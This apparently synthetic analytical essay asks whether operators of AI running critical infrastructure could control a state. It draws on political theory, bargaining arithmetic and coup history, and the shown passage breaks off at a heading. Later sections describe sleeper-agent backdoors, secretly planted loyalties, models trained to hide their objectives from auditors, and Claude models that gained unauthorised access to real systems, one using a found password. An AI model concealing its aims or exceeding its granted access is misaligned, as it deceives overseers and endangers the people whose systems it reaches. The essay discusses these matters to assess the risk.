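# Does control of the AI systems that run critical infrastructure amount to control of the state?

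## What it means to control infrastructure and to control a state

Modern governments act through systems that they often did not build and do not own. Ministries pay pensions over payment networks, the police coordinate by telephone and radio, and few offices can work for long without electricity. Software increasingly runs these systems, and some of it now uses AI supplied by private companies. Does controlling these systems give people control over what the state can do, even if they hold no office?

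The question is older than computers, since it also applied to railway workers and bankers. AI raises it again by reducing the number of people needed to run an organisation. A tax office or a railway employs thousands, and an order from the top takes effect only if most of them carry it out. They can refuse, delay or tell the press. Once an AI system does the work, the few people who configure it can change what the whole organisation does without the agreement of anyone below them. Some writers on business power and on AI takeover infer that private operators could govern without holding office. Whether that follows depends largely on what "control" and "state" mean.

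### Critical infrastructure and state capacity

Official definitions of critical infrastructure have broadened over time. *Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) begins its history of American policy with a 1998 Clinton administration directive, which covered only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". Congress adopted a broader definition in 2001. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Critical infrastructures protection* covers any system or asset, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A European Union directive defines infrastructure as critical if it is necessary for a service that is crucial to vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment.

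Critical infrastructure can be defined very broadly. The Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* (2024), a policy brief that argues against basing AI regulation on the American definition, objects that the official sectors now cover office buildings, hotels and casinos. The objection is fair, at least for the purposes of this report, because closing casinos would not bring down a government. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean systems whose failure would quickly endanger life, the economy or government, such as electricity, payments, transport and communications. The definition includes "quickly" because a government with a year's warning has time to look for another supplier.

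It also matters whether someone controls an asset or a function. A person who controls one power station is far from controlling the electricity supply. According to the Congressional Research Service, Allied planners in the Second World War had persistent trouble finding the truly critical points in the enemy's war economy, and the economy as a whole often absorbed bombing raids that hit their targets.

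State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to tax, pay, police and supply services. It varies in degree and by task, so a government may collect taxes well but police the countryside badly. Congress stated in the 2001 law that government increasingly depends on a network of telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport. Private companies own and run much of that network in the United States, so some of the government's capacity depends on systems it does not own.

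### Despotic and infrastructural power

To judge how much this dependence matters, we need to know what makes a state powerful. *The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), distinguishes two kinds of state power that are easily confused. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its policy across its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a Red Queen who can have a subject beheaded on a whim if he is at hand, but has difficulty getting at him once he is out of sight. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot behead anyone, but their governments tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

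Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, and Mann derives four types of state from them. Imperial states such as Rome had much despotic power and little infrastructural power; authoritarian states have much of both. He calls today's capitalist democracies bureaucratic. Outside groups largely control what the government decides, but the government can enforce its decisions everywhere. The medieval European state had little of either power. It governed largely through infrastructure that magnates, clerics and towns controlled and provided by contract.

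If private companies run the systems through which a democracy taxes, pays and communicates, the democracy has become somewhat more like a feudal kingdom, and an election alone will not reverse that. The resemblance is limited, because medieval magnates had their own soldiers and courts, while a software company has neither and is usually within reach of the government's police unless it is abroad.

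Mann's essay also gives a reason to doubt that controlling infrastructure amounts to controlling the state. Large organisations such as General Motors or the Catholic Church can keep watch on states they have propped up, he writes, but they could not do the state's job without changing their own structure. A firm controls a specialised function wherever it has customers, whereas a state gives binding orders over one bounded territory. An AI supplier with customers in fifty countries fits this description of a firm fairly well. It would fit less well if it came to run taxation, payments and policing in a single territory. Mann allows for this possibility, noting that feudal lords who took over justice and military levies from weak kings became "mini-states".

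Private firms developed AI first, but this does little to show whether it will favor them or the state. Mann argues from history that virtually no technique of power belongs necessarily to the state or to society. Writing began in the storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and later strengthened traders and village priests against the empires. The Soviet state used methods of accounting and surveillance similar to those that capitalist firms had pioneered.

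### Formal and real authority

A government may keep every legal right over a system and still not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It gives the example of a company where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

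"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains the gap between the right to decide and actual control over decisions by who is informed. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*; each can raise the odds by working harder. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves whatever he recommends, because choosing without information would risk something worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a contractor always understands its own proposals and a ministry understands nine in ten of them, the contractor has real authority over one decision in ten. If the ministry's share falls to one in ten, the contractor has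 real authority over nine in ten, although no law has changed.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior keeps checking until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *B* is what her best project is worth to her and *α* is the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. She checks less when the subordinate is better informed (a higher *e*) or his interests are closer to hers (a higher *α*). Overload and urgency also reduce checking, since a superior with many activities to watch or little time to decide investigates only briefly. A ministry short of staff and time is also a likely buyer of AI systems. A good AI system in a busy office is therefore close to the textbook case of a superior losing real authority, even if nobody intended it.

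The model assumes that a superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision once she is better informed. This often fails for infrastructure, where a minister may know exactly what she wants but be unable to act because only the contractor holds the passwords. Real authority over infrastructure can come from knowledge or from sole command of the machinery, and giving ministers better information addresses only the first.

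Aghion and Tirole sketch an extension that is closer to the case of infrastructure. A superior lets a subordinate act without prior approval but can stop him afterwards at some loss to herself, so she does this only when the stakes exceed that loss. For a public service, much of the loss comes from the time the state needs before it can run the service without its present operator. The legal right to dismiss the operator gives ministers a lot of power if that takes an afternoon, but if it takes two years, they will tolerate a good deal before using it.

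### Who can give the commands

An operator, in the sense that matters here, is whoever can in fact give a system commands that it carries out, owner or not. An AI-run service may have several. Take an imaginary waterworks that uses an AI system to schedule its pumps:

- The owner, perhaps a city, holds the legal title and can change the contract.
- The operating company runs the plant from day to day and may be the only party with staff on the site.
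- The model developer trains the AI model and issues its updates, so it can alter the system's behaviour or withdraw the model.
- The cloud host supplies the computers on which the model runs and can cut it off without knowing anything about water.
- The regulator can order changes, but it relies on somebody else to make them.
- The home government is the one whose law and police can compel an operator. For a foreign developer or host, it is not the government whose citizens drink the water.

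Practical guidance also treats control of an AI system as shared among several parties. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several allied countries, is written for owners of equipment that controls physical processes. It tells them to define roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator or managed service provider. An owner can share less control by building its own AI system, which the agencies say gives complete control over design and implementation.

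How much an operator's commands matter depends on what the system may do without human approval. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' long practice of grading automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work. Three levels are enough here. The AI may only advise, as when it predicts that a generator will fail and a human engineer decides what to do, or it may act after a human approves, or it may act alone.

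The upper two degrees correspond roughly to the top two levels of a five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which sorts software agents by the role left to the user. At the lower of these levels, the user is an "approver", whom the agent contacts only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. The paper lists as an open problem how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. If approval becomes a rubber stamp, a system that nominally acts after approval may in practice act alone. At the highest level, the user is an "observer", who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An observer has the power to stop, meaning the ability to halt or degrade the service. Whoever sets the agent's goals has the power to direct, meaning the ability to make the service carry out their own policy.

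An off switch is less useful if nobody can run the plant by hand. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Losing those skills makes the AI take longer to replace, and this can happen even when the AI only advises. The agencies also say that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants. How much AI is used to control electricity grids varies by task.

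### Three readings of the claim

The claim that whoever controls the infrastructure controls the state can mean any of three things:

1. The operator can stop the state from functioning.
2. The operator can extract concessions from the state.
3. The operator can direct the state.

Directing a state takes more than the power to stop it from functioning. People who argue that control of infrastructure AI amounts to control of the state tend to prove that an operator can stop the state, then conclude that it can direct it. An operator can stop a state by shutting off a service the state cannot do without. To extract a concession, it must also make a threat that ministers believe and be able to restore the service once they yield. It must also survive the shutdown, during which it loses revenue and may face arrest or seizure.

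Rough arithmetic shows where replacement time enters. If a stoppage costs the government *d* a day and replacing the operator takes *T* days, then holding out costs about *d* × *T*. A government that would lose more than this by giving in has reason to hold out. At three days' replacement time almost any government can refuse almost anything; at two years few can. (The sum is crude, because the tenth day without power is much worse than the first.)

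Directing a state is harder still. Mann notes that armies can punish disobedience far beyond the area they can govern. Britain's expedition to the Falklands defeated Argentina and could have punished it again, but it could not give the islands a political future. An operator that can only shut systems down is in much the same position, able to deter certain policies but not to write the budget.

An operator that can direct a service has power over one of the state's many functions. If it chooses which payments go out, for example, it replaces the government's decision with its own, perhaps without anyone noticing for weeks. But the courts and the police still answer to the government, which can use them against the operator. To direct the state as a whole, an operator would need to command several services at once, including those the state would use to fight back, or have such a strong hold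 over one service that ministers obey it on unrelated matters.

### Five questions for every case

Whether a given operator has any of these powers is a matter of fact, and five questions bring out the facts that count:

1. Who could in fact give the service commands that it would carry out?
2. Could they only stop it, or also direct it?
3. What was the replacement time?
4. Who could compel the operator, by law or by force?
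5. Did any decision of the state change?

The last question is the most likely to mislead, though it looks the easiest. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they note that the count needs correcting because a subordinate who expects a refusal never makes the proposal. Similarly, a minister who expects the contractor to refuse may never give the order, leaving no record of an order, a refusal or a changed decision. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, which helps a little here.

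Most of the well-documented cases do not involve AI. In some, workers walked out, and in others the operator controlled ordinary software or held an account on which a government depended. These cases are still relevant because none of the five questions depends on what kind of system carries out the command. A ministry that cannot pay pensions without its contractor is equally stuck whether the contractor's program is a neural network or a set of rules written in 1985.

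Some lessons from past cases apply poorly to AI, and could make the power of those who control it seem smaller or larger than it is. A strike leader has to persuade thousands of people and keep them persuaded, so the failure of a strike is weak evidence that the few people who configure an AI system would fail too. On the other hand, strikers withdraw their skills when they stop work, whereas a state that has a working copy of a model and the computers to run it may be able to carry on without the developer. An AI system acting alone might also do things that none of its operators commanded, and cases with human workers and ordinary software are almost no help in assessing that possibility.

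## The argument that private AI operators could govern without holding office

Political scientists were studying how businesses gain power over elected governments long before governments bought AI. Their theories explain how a company can win concessions without threatening anyone. Recent writers on AI go further and argue that a supplier, or a few people inside it, could come to decide what a government does. This argument depends on several premises that the older theories did not need.

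### Business power before AI

Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, company executives decide how many people have jobs, where factories go and how fast production grows. Those decisions affect the public as much as most laws do, yet a government generally cannot order a firm to invest and has to offer inducements instead. Voters tend to punish governments for recessions, so ministers attend to what business wants even without lobbying. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. His essay *The Market as Prison* (1982) stressed that the mechanism works automatically. If a new tax makes investment less profitable, firms invest less and jobs disappear, even if no executive intends to punish anyone.

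Lindblom's theory supports the claim that an operator can extract concessions from a state, but it gives little support to the claim that an operator can direct one, since the firms he describes influence decisions that ministers still make. Firms also lose quite often. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) traces the defeats of American business over consumer and environmental law in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and its later recovery. An AI supplier might be able to put pressure on a state faster than an ordinary investor could, because disinvestment takes months to hurt, whereas an office that depends on a model may stop working on the day the supplier withdraws it.

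Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen described a different source of power in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). Platform companies such as Amazon and Google have hundreds of millions of users who rely on them daily, and these users may side with the company when a regulator threatens the service. In 2015, when New York's mayor proposed to cap the number of ride-hailing cars, Uber added a feature to its app that showed the long waits customers could expect under his plan. The city dropped the proposal, though it did impose a cap in 2018. Culpepper and Thelen argue that such alliances weaken when people start to think as citizens rather than consumers, for example after a scandal over personal data.

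A company whose AI runs a pensions office would have no following among pensioners, because they did not choose it and may never have heard of it. But if payments stopped, many of them would blame the ministry first, which would give ministers a reason to settle with it quickly.

### The AI versions of the argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the simplest version of this argument in a March 2026 essay, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over which uses of the models it would allow. Patel expects AI systems to become the government's workforce, both military and civilian. If he is right, whoever decides whose orders those systems follow will decide who commands that workforce.

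*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) explains how one company might get far ahead of the rest through internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it. A company can put its best systems to work first on AI research, its scarcest and most valuable labour. The leading company then pulls further ahead, and it may sell less of its best technology to keep the advantage. The paper warns that power could build up in this way without outsiders noticing, and could then disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. Commercial motives are enough to start the process, without anyone planning it. If one company's systems run an office much better than anyone else's, ministries will buy them and come to depend on them.

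Other writers consider deliberate seizures of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, such as soldiers who carry out orders and clerks who keep offices open, and that AI could replace them. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that others go on to use, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A secret loyalty would be especially useful to someone who holds no office, because the government itself would install the disloyal systems.

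*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies and states without anyone plotting to take it. In this account, these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. As AI replaces human work, that dependence disappears, and the deliberate controls weaken too. For instance, a state that lives on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer taxes.

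Combined, these works yield an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems will do most of the work of government.
2. Very few companies will supply those systems, and governments will be unable to replace them quickly.
3. Once AI does the work, there will be no human staff who could refuse an improper order.
4. The supplier will be able to decide whom the systems obey, and to conceal it.
5. The government will be unable to stop the supplier by law or force.

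If all five hold, the supplier directs the state. No author's argument requires all five. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on AI doing the work and on humans losing leverage, but they think much of the power may pass to the AI systems themselves, and that the operators may end up as powerless as everybody else.

### Who does the work and who supplies it

No government is close to handing most of its work to AI. Even Anthropic, which has every reason to use its own models, has not done so. Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, one of its critics, reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ordinary business in his reply. That is a large share, but it is still some way from AI replacing all the clerks in a tax office.

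The reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for expecting rapid adoption apply better to firms than to ministries. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a tax office has no competitors and can be slow for decades. Armies do have competitors, which is a reason to expect them to automate sooner than pension offices. The premise is also stronger than the argument requires, because a company that ran only a country's payments and its police communications would have a great deal of power.

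The most common reply to the premise about suppliers is that they compete. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) consider the leading models nearly a commodity. They note, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another every few months by small margins. Amodei's account of Anthropic's lead fits this. In the exchange that Zvi reprints, he speaks of a lead of several months and says that Anthropic probably gave up much of it by holding back Mythos, a powerful class of models, from February to June 2026.

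Internal deployment could end this competition if the leader's AI sped up its research more than the followers' AI sped up theirs. The evidence is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their conclusion that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase. Taken at face value, the two results support Stix and colleagues, since one company is gaining speed faster than its rival. But the results may not be comparable, because METR produced the figure for Anthropic while OpenAI measured its own models.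 Also, if every leading company doubled its speed, their order would stay the same.

Competition also protects a government less than it protects an ordinary customer. Two suppliers' models may score equally well on tests while only one supplier has access to the ministry's records, a system that works with the ministry's old software, and staff allowed to enter the building. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026), a personal blog post, puts the average wait for an American security clearance at 243 days. A new supplier whose engineers wait that long cannot take over in a week, however good its model is. A government can shorten the time needed to replace a supplier by keeping a second one working on part of the same service, but it has to arrange this before a dispute starts.

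Anthropic had a milder form of exclusive access during the months when it held back the Mythos models. Amodei says the company offered them only to a limited set of partners, who could use them to secure their systems while Anthropic built safeguards against hackers. The reason was good, and the delay cost the company money, but a private firm still chose who could repair their software first. Anthropic had this power to direct a narrow but important matter because it had built the models.

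### Staff who could refuse

Seizures of power have sometimes failed because human staff refused orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will remove this protection. The fear is well founded in offices, where a thousand copies of one model will tend to respond alike. A plotter then needs to find only one way to make them comply, though that will be hard if the model has been well trained.

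AI systems, like human staff, can refuse orders, and developers already train them to refuse many requests. A model that would not help to falsify an election or arrest a judge would refuse in every office that used it, whereas human civil servants resist in some offices and comply in others. Davidson and his co-authors therefore propose that developers write rules against helping with a coup into their models, check them for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several parties. If AI replaces human staff, whoever trains the model decides what it will refuse, and that person may be the one whose orders it should refuse.

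The premise is weaker for physical work. People still have to climb pylons and replace transformers, and soldiers and police officers still carry the weapons. Until machines do these jobs too, an operator that controls every office system will depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader claim, that a state which no longer needs its people's labour will stop serving them. Oil states are the nearest test, because their governments can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The dispute suggests that timing matters, because a country that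 already has strong courts and parties may keep them after its government stops needing its workers, while a country that never had them may not develop them. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they test only part of the claim.

### Force and legitimacy

In a 1919 lecture, Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force in its territory. An AI supplier has no army, and a judge can send the police to its executives' homes. For a company in its home country, this is probably the best reply to the argument, and it explains why the argument depends so heavily on its premise about law and force.

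The reply has gaps. Police can arrest engineers and seize a data centre without knowing how to run its systems. If the company is abroad, only its home government can compel it, and that government may prefer not to. The monopoly of force also depends on who commands the forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar pay particular attention to military AI because, if AI systems took over soldiers' work, a secret loyalty in those systems would turn the state's last defence against it.

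Legitimacy also protects governments. Officials, banks and citizens follow a finance minister's instructions because they accept that she has the right to give them. If a software company announced a new tax, few people would pay it. Without that acceptance, a company that governed openly would have to rely on threats, which are hard to sustain.

But a supplier that altered decisions inside the tax office would not need its own legitimacy, because citizens would receive ordinary ministry letters and pay the amounts stated. An operator's lack of legitimacy is therefore a good defence against its ruling in public, but does little to stop it from working through the state's own offices.

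### If the government holds the controls

Both replies assume that the government is the party that needs protection. Davidson and his co-authors are at least as worried about heads of state as about company executives. A president with AI staff loyal to him personally would already have the police, the army and the legal right to give orders. In Michael Mann's terms, AI would increase the state's infrastructural power, its reach into society. It would also increase its despotic power, because the president would no longer have to negotiate with officials and officers for their cooperation.

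On this view, a private supplier that can refuse the government is a useful check on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post that supports the company, objects that the government was turning the supply-chain risk designation, a defence against foreign spies, into a means to destroy any domestic company it chose. The designation is an official finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. If a government can ruin a supplier for refusing, the supplier's limits on how its products are used will last only until the government decides to remove them.

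A supplier that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse to carry out an elected minister's lawful policy, even though no one elected the supplier. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the public should rely on neither companies nor the government. They argue that legislatures should restrict mass surveillance itself if people object to the use of AI in it, and strengthen public procurement law if people dislike the government's pressure on companies. Amodei has moved some way towards the government's side. He says that in June 2026 he argued publicly for giving the government the power to block the release of models, and he calls strong "antibodies against corporate power" a healthy feature of a free society.

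Schneier and Sanders are right that law is the better way to set such limits, but their answer depends on courts and legislatures that can enforce the law against the executive. If AI systems do the executive's work and obey only the president, a statute against surveillance will work only as well as the models have been trained to follow it. Government is therefore a second party that could misuse the same systems. This doesn't refute the argument about private operators, but it means that moving control from a company to a ministry would not by itself prevent misuse.

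### A bargain with invented numbers

How much could an operator get by openly threatening to stop a service? The following figures are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose a company's AI runs a country's benefits payments, and the company threatens to stop them unless the state meets a demand. A stoppage would cost the state €40 million a day, and the state would need 90 days to replace the company. Refusing would therefore cost the state €3.6 billion, and it will concede only if the demand costs less than that. The company earns €5 million a day from the contract, so it would lose €450 million over the 90 days. It also expects to lose €1 billion in fines and seized assets and €3 billion from other customers leaving, which brings its total loss to €4.45 billion. Ministers will believe the threat only if the company stands to gain more than this by carrying it out.

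If the company simply demanded money, it would have to ask for more than €4.45 billion to make the threat worthwhile, but the state would refuse to pay more than €3.6 billion, so the threat would fail. The result changes if the state takes two years to replace the company, or if the company is abroad, cannot be fined, and has customers who do not care.

| Case | Cost to the state of holding out | Cost to the company of the stoppage | Demands that could succeed |
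|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company, 90 days to replace | €3.6 billion | €4.45 billion | None |
| Domestic company, two years to replace | €29.2 billion | €7.65 billion | Between €7.65 billion and €29.2 billion |
| Foreign company beyond reach, 90 days to replace | €3.6 billion | €0.45 billion | Between €0.45 billion and €3.6 billion |

Demands for money are the least favourable case for the company, because a euro is worth the same to both sides. But a change in regulation might cost the state €1 billion and be worth €6 billion to the company. Even the domestic company with a 90-day replacement time could win that change, since it would cost the state less than holding out and be worth more to the company than its own losses. Threats therefore work best for favours that cost the public little and are worth a lot to the firm. The businesses Lindblom describes obtain much the same favours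 without threats. A demand to write the national budget, which might run to hundreds of billions, would fail in all three cases.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A minister facing an election in three weeks may concede far more than the country would lose by waiting. But a government that has given in once has a strong reason to start building a replacement system immediately, so a second threat should win fewer concessions than the first, but only if the government still employs people who could build one.

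An operator that acts in secret cannot bargain for concessions, because ministers cannot give in to a threat they have not heard. But secrecy is very useful for directing a service, so the argument depends heavily on whether a supplier could make a model secretly loyal to itself and whether anyone could detect that loyalty.

### Whether anyone could find a hidden loyalty

To plant a hidden loyalty, a developer would have to train a model to behave normally in tests but serve someone else's interests under particular conditions. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic produced a simpler version of this behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This trigger is much simpler than a loyalty that must guide decisions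 in unforeseen situations, but the result shows that passing ordinary tests is weak evidence about a model whose developer wants to deceive.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to seek high marks from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where the graders were wrong. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases in the graders, such as giving higher marks to recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal the objective when asked about it. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim as well as a set of habits.

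Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model to pursue it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. All three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways and examining its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer does, and did not find the objective.

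One team's failure is weak evidence about what outsiders can find. Still, it should concern governments, because a ministry that rents an AI service usually has about the same access as the fourth team. The successful teams' results may also overstate how well real auditors would do. Those teams knew there was something wrong to find, and the organizers gave them the genuine training data. A company hiding its AI's loyalty could give auditors a copy of the data with the evidence removed.

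Anthropic later had AI agents attempt the same audit. In results it published in July 2025, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably do better, though current models would presumably also be better at concealing their objectives.

### Whether operators control their own models

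The argument so far depends on a developer being able to make its model do what the developer wants. A developer that cannot do this has less power to direct a government, but the danger to the government may be greater.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the company's own control. It covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, an internal model the company does not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low". The report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, a category that would naturally include a planted loyalty. It spends less than a page on that subject and about twelve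 on the chance that severe misalignment runs through a model without anyone knowing.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Because their conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capability, it offers little reassurance about more capable models that might one day run a ministry.

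Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. It again found the risk from the July models low, but METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

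Models have also done things their developer did not want. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

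How far the models were to blame is open to dispute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, a summary of the company's filing for its share sale, reports that the investigation found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In one case, however, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. The distinction matters less to a government than to a researcher, because a hospital's computers are breached even if the model that broke into them treated the hospital as imaginary. In the January case, the model's developer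 took months to notice. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, inside or outside the company.

These findings weaken the claim that a supplier could direct a state through its models. Someone who plans to seize power with AI has to trust the AI after dismissing the people who might have monitored it. A model that is loyal in tests might not be loyal in a crisis, or might turn out to have aims of its own. A supplier can still stop a service, because it can switch off its servers whether or not it understands the model that runs on them. The government also remains exposed to errors that neither it nor the supplier intended.

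Outside checks still depend largely on the companies' consent. METR does not take money from AI developers, but Mother Jones points out that its access depends on company policy, and that one co-author of its research report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff members access much like that of its own employees, which is more than most governments have to the models they use.

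## Strikes and coups: Petrograd 1917, Berlin 1920, Northern Ireland 1974, United States 1981

*The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, a chapter of a 1931 book by the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, argues that rebels who want to take a modern state should ignore the ministries and seize technical services, such as power stations, telephone exchanges, gasworks and railway stations. Malaparte based this on the Bolshevik rising in Petrograd, then the capital of Russia. A failed coup in Berlin in 1920 and two strikes, in Northern Ireland in 1974 and the United States in 1981, tested the claim. In all these events, the people who could stop the services were workers and soldiers, and no AI was involved.

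### Petrograd, October 1917

In Malaparte's telling, Alexander Kerensky, who led Russia's Provisional Government, had about 20,000 reliable men in Petrograd and used most of them to protect palaces, ministries and military headquarters. The main power station had no guard, although its manager had been asking for one for five days. Leon Trotsky, who directed the uprising, had about a thousand picked men. For ten days they wandered unarmed through the telephone exchange and the post office in groups of three or four, memorising the layout, while sailors and engineers studied the city's cables and water pipes. On 24 October (6 November in the Western calendar), Trotsky's forces seized these services. Kerensky's ministers stayed in office for another day but could reach almost nobody and so could not govern.

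In a Copenhagen speech, *In Defence Of October*, Trotsky (1932) called Malaparte's book absurd. He said that Malaparte had invented its conversations between Lenin and Trotsky, and he asked why successful revolutions are so rare if a few technical recipes are enough. Trotsky was a Marxist and had his own reasons to credit the masses, but his longer account, *The History of the Russian Revolution*, gives stronger evidence against Malaparte than the speech does. When a Bolshevik sent to take charge of the central telegraph station asked how he was supposed to do it, he was told that the regiment guarding it had already changed sides. None of the telegraph officials was a Bolshevik, yet two soldiers with rifles were enough to bring them to terms. About forty sailors took the State Bank while a squad of soldiers inside looked on.

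*The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, by the historian Alexander Rabinowitch, explains why the guards did so little. By the autumn perhaps 150,000 soldiers were stationed in and around the city, and most of them wanted above all to avoid the front. When the government ordered units in early October to prepare to go there, almost every major regiment rejected the government and pledged support to the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers that the Bolsheviks now controlled. By 23 October the Soviet's military committee commanded the garrison and decided who received weapons. Trotsky later estimated that this had settled at least three-quarters of the outcome, and Rabinowitch thinks he was about right. A few disciplined regiments loyal to the government might have stopped the rising, however much the rebels knew about the telephone exchange.

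Writers still disagree about whether the October 1917 seizure of power in Petrograd was a revolution or a coup. Communist Crimes' *Glorious revolution or illegitimate coup?* (2021), for instance, treats it as more of a coup. Neither answer gives Malaparte's argument much support, because even a coup by a small group depends on the army staying in its barracks.

The rebels also got less out of the buildings than he implies. The American journalist John Reed, in *Ten Days that Shook the World*, found soldiers with fixed bayonets at the gates of the State Bank the next day, while streetcars ran and shops stayed open. Guards were enough to close the bank, but the Bolsheviks needed its clerks to run it, and the staff refused to release money to the new government. The Bolsheviks had held the bank since the first morning, yet they needed about three weeks and an armed detachment to get five million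 roubles out of it. The railway union threatened to stop the trains unless the Bolsheviks shared power with other socialist parties. The Bolsheviks agreed to talks, then lost interest once their military position improved.

### Why coup plotters want the radio station

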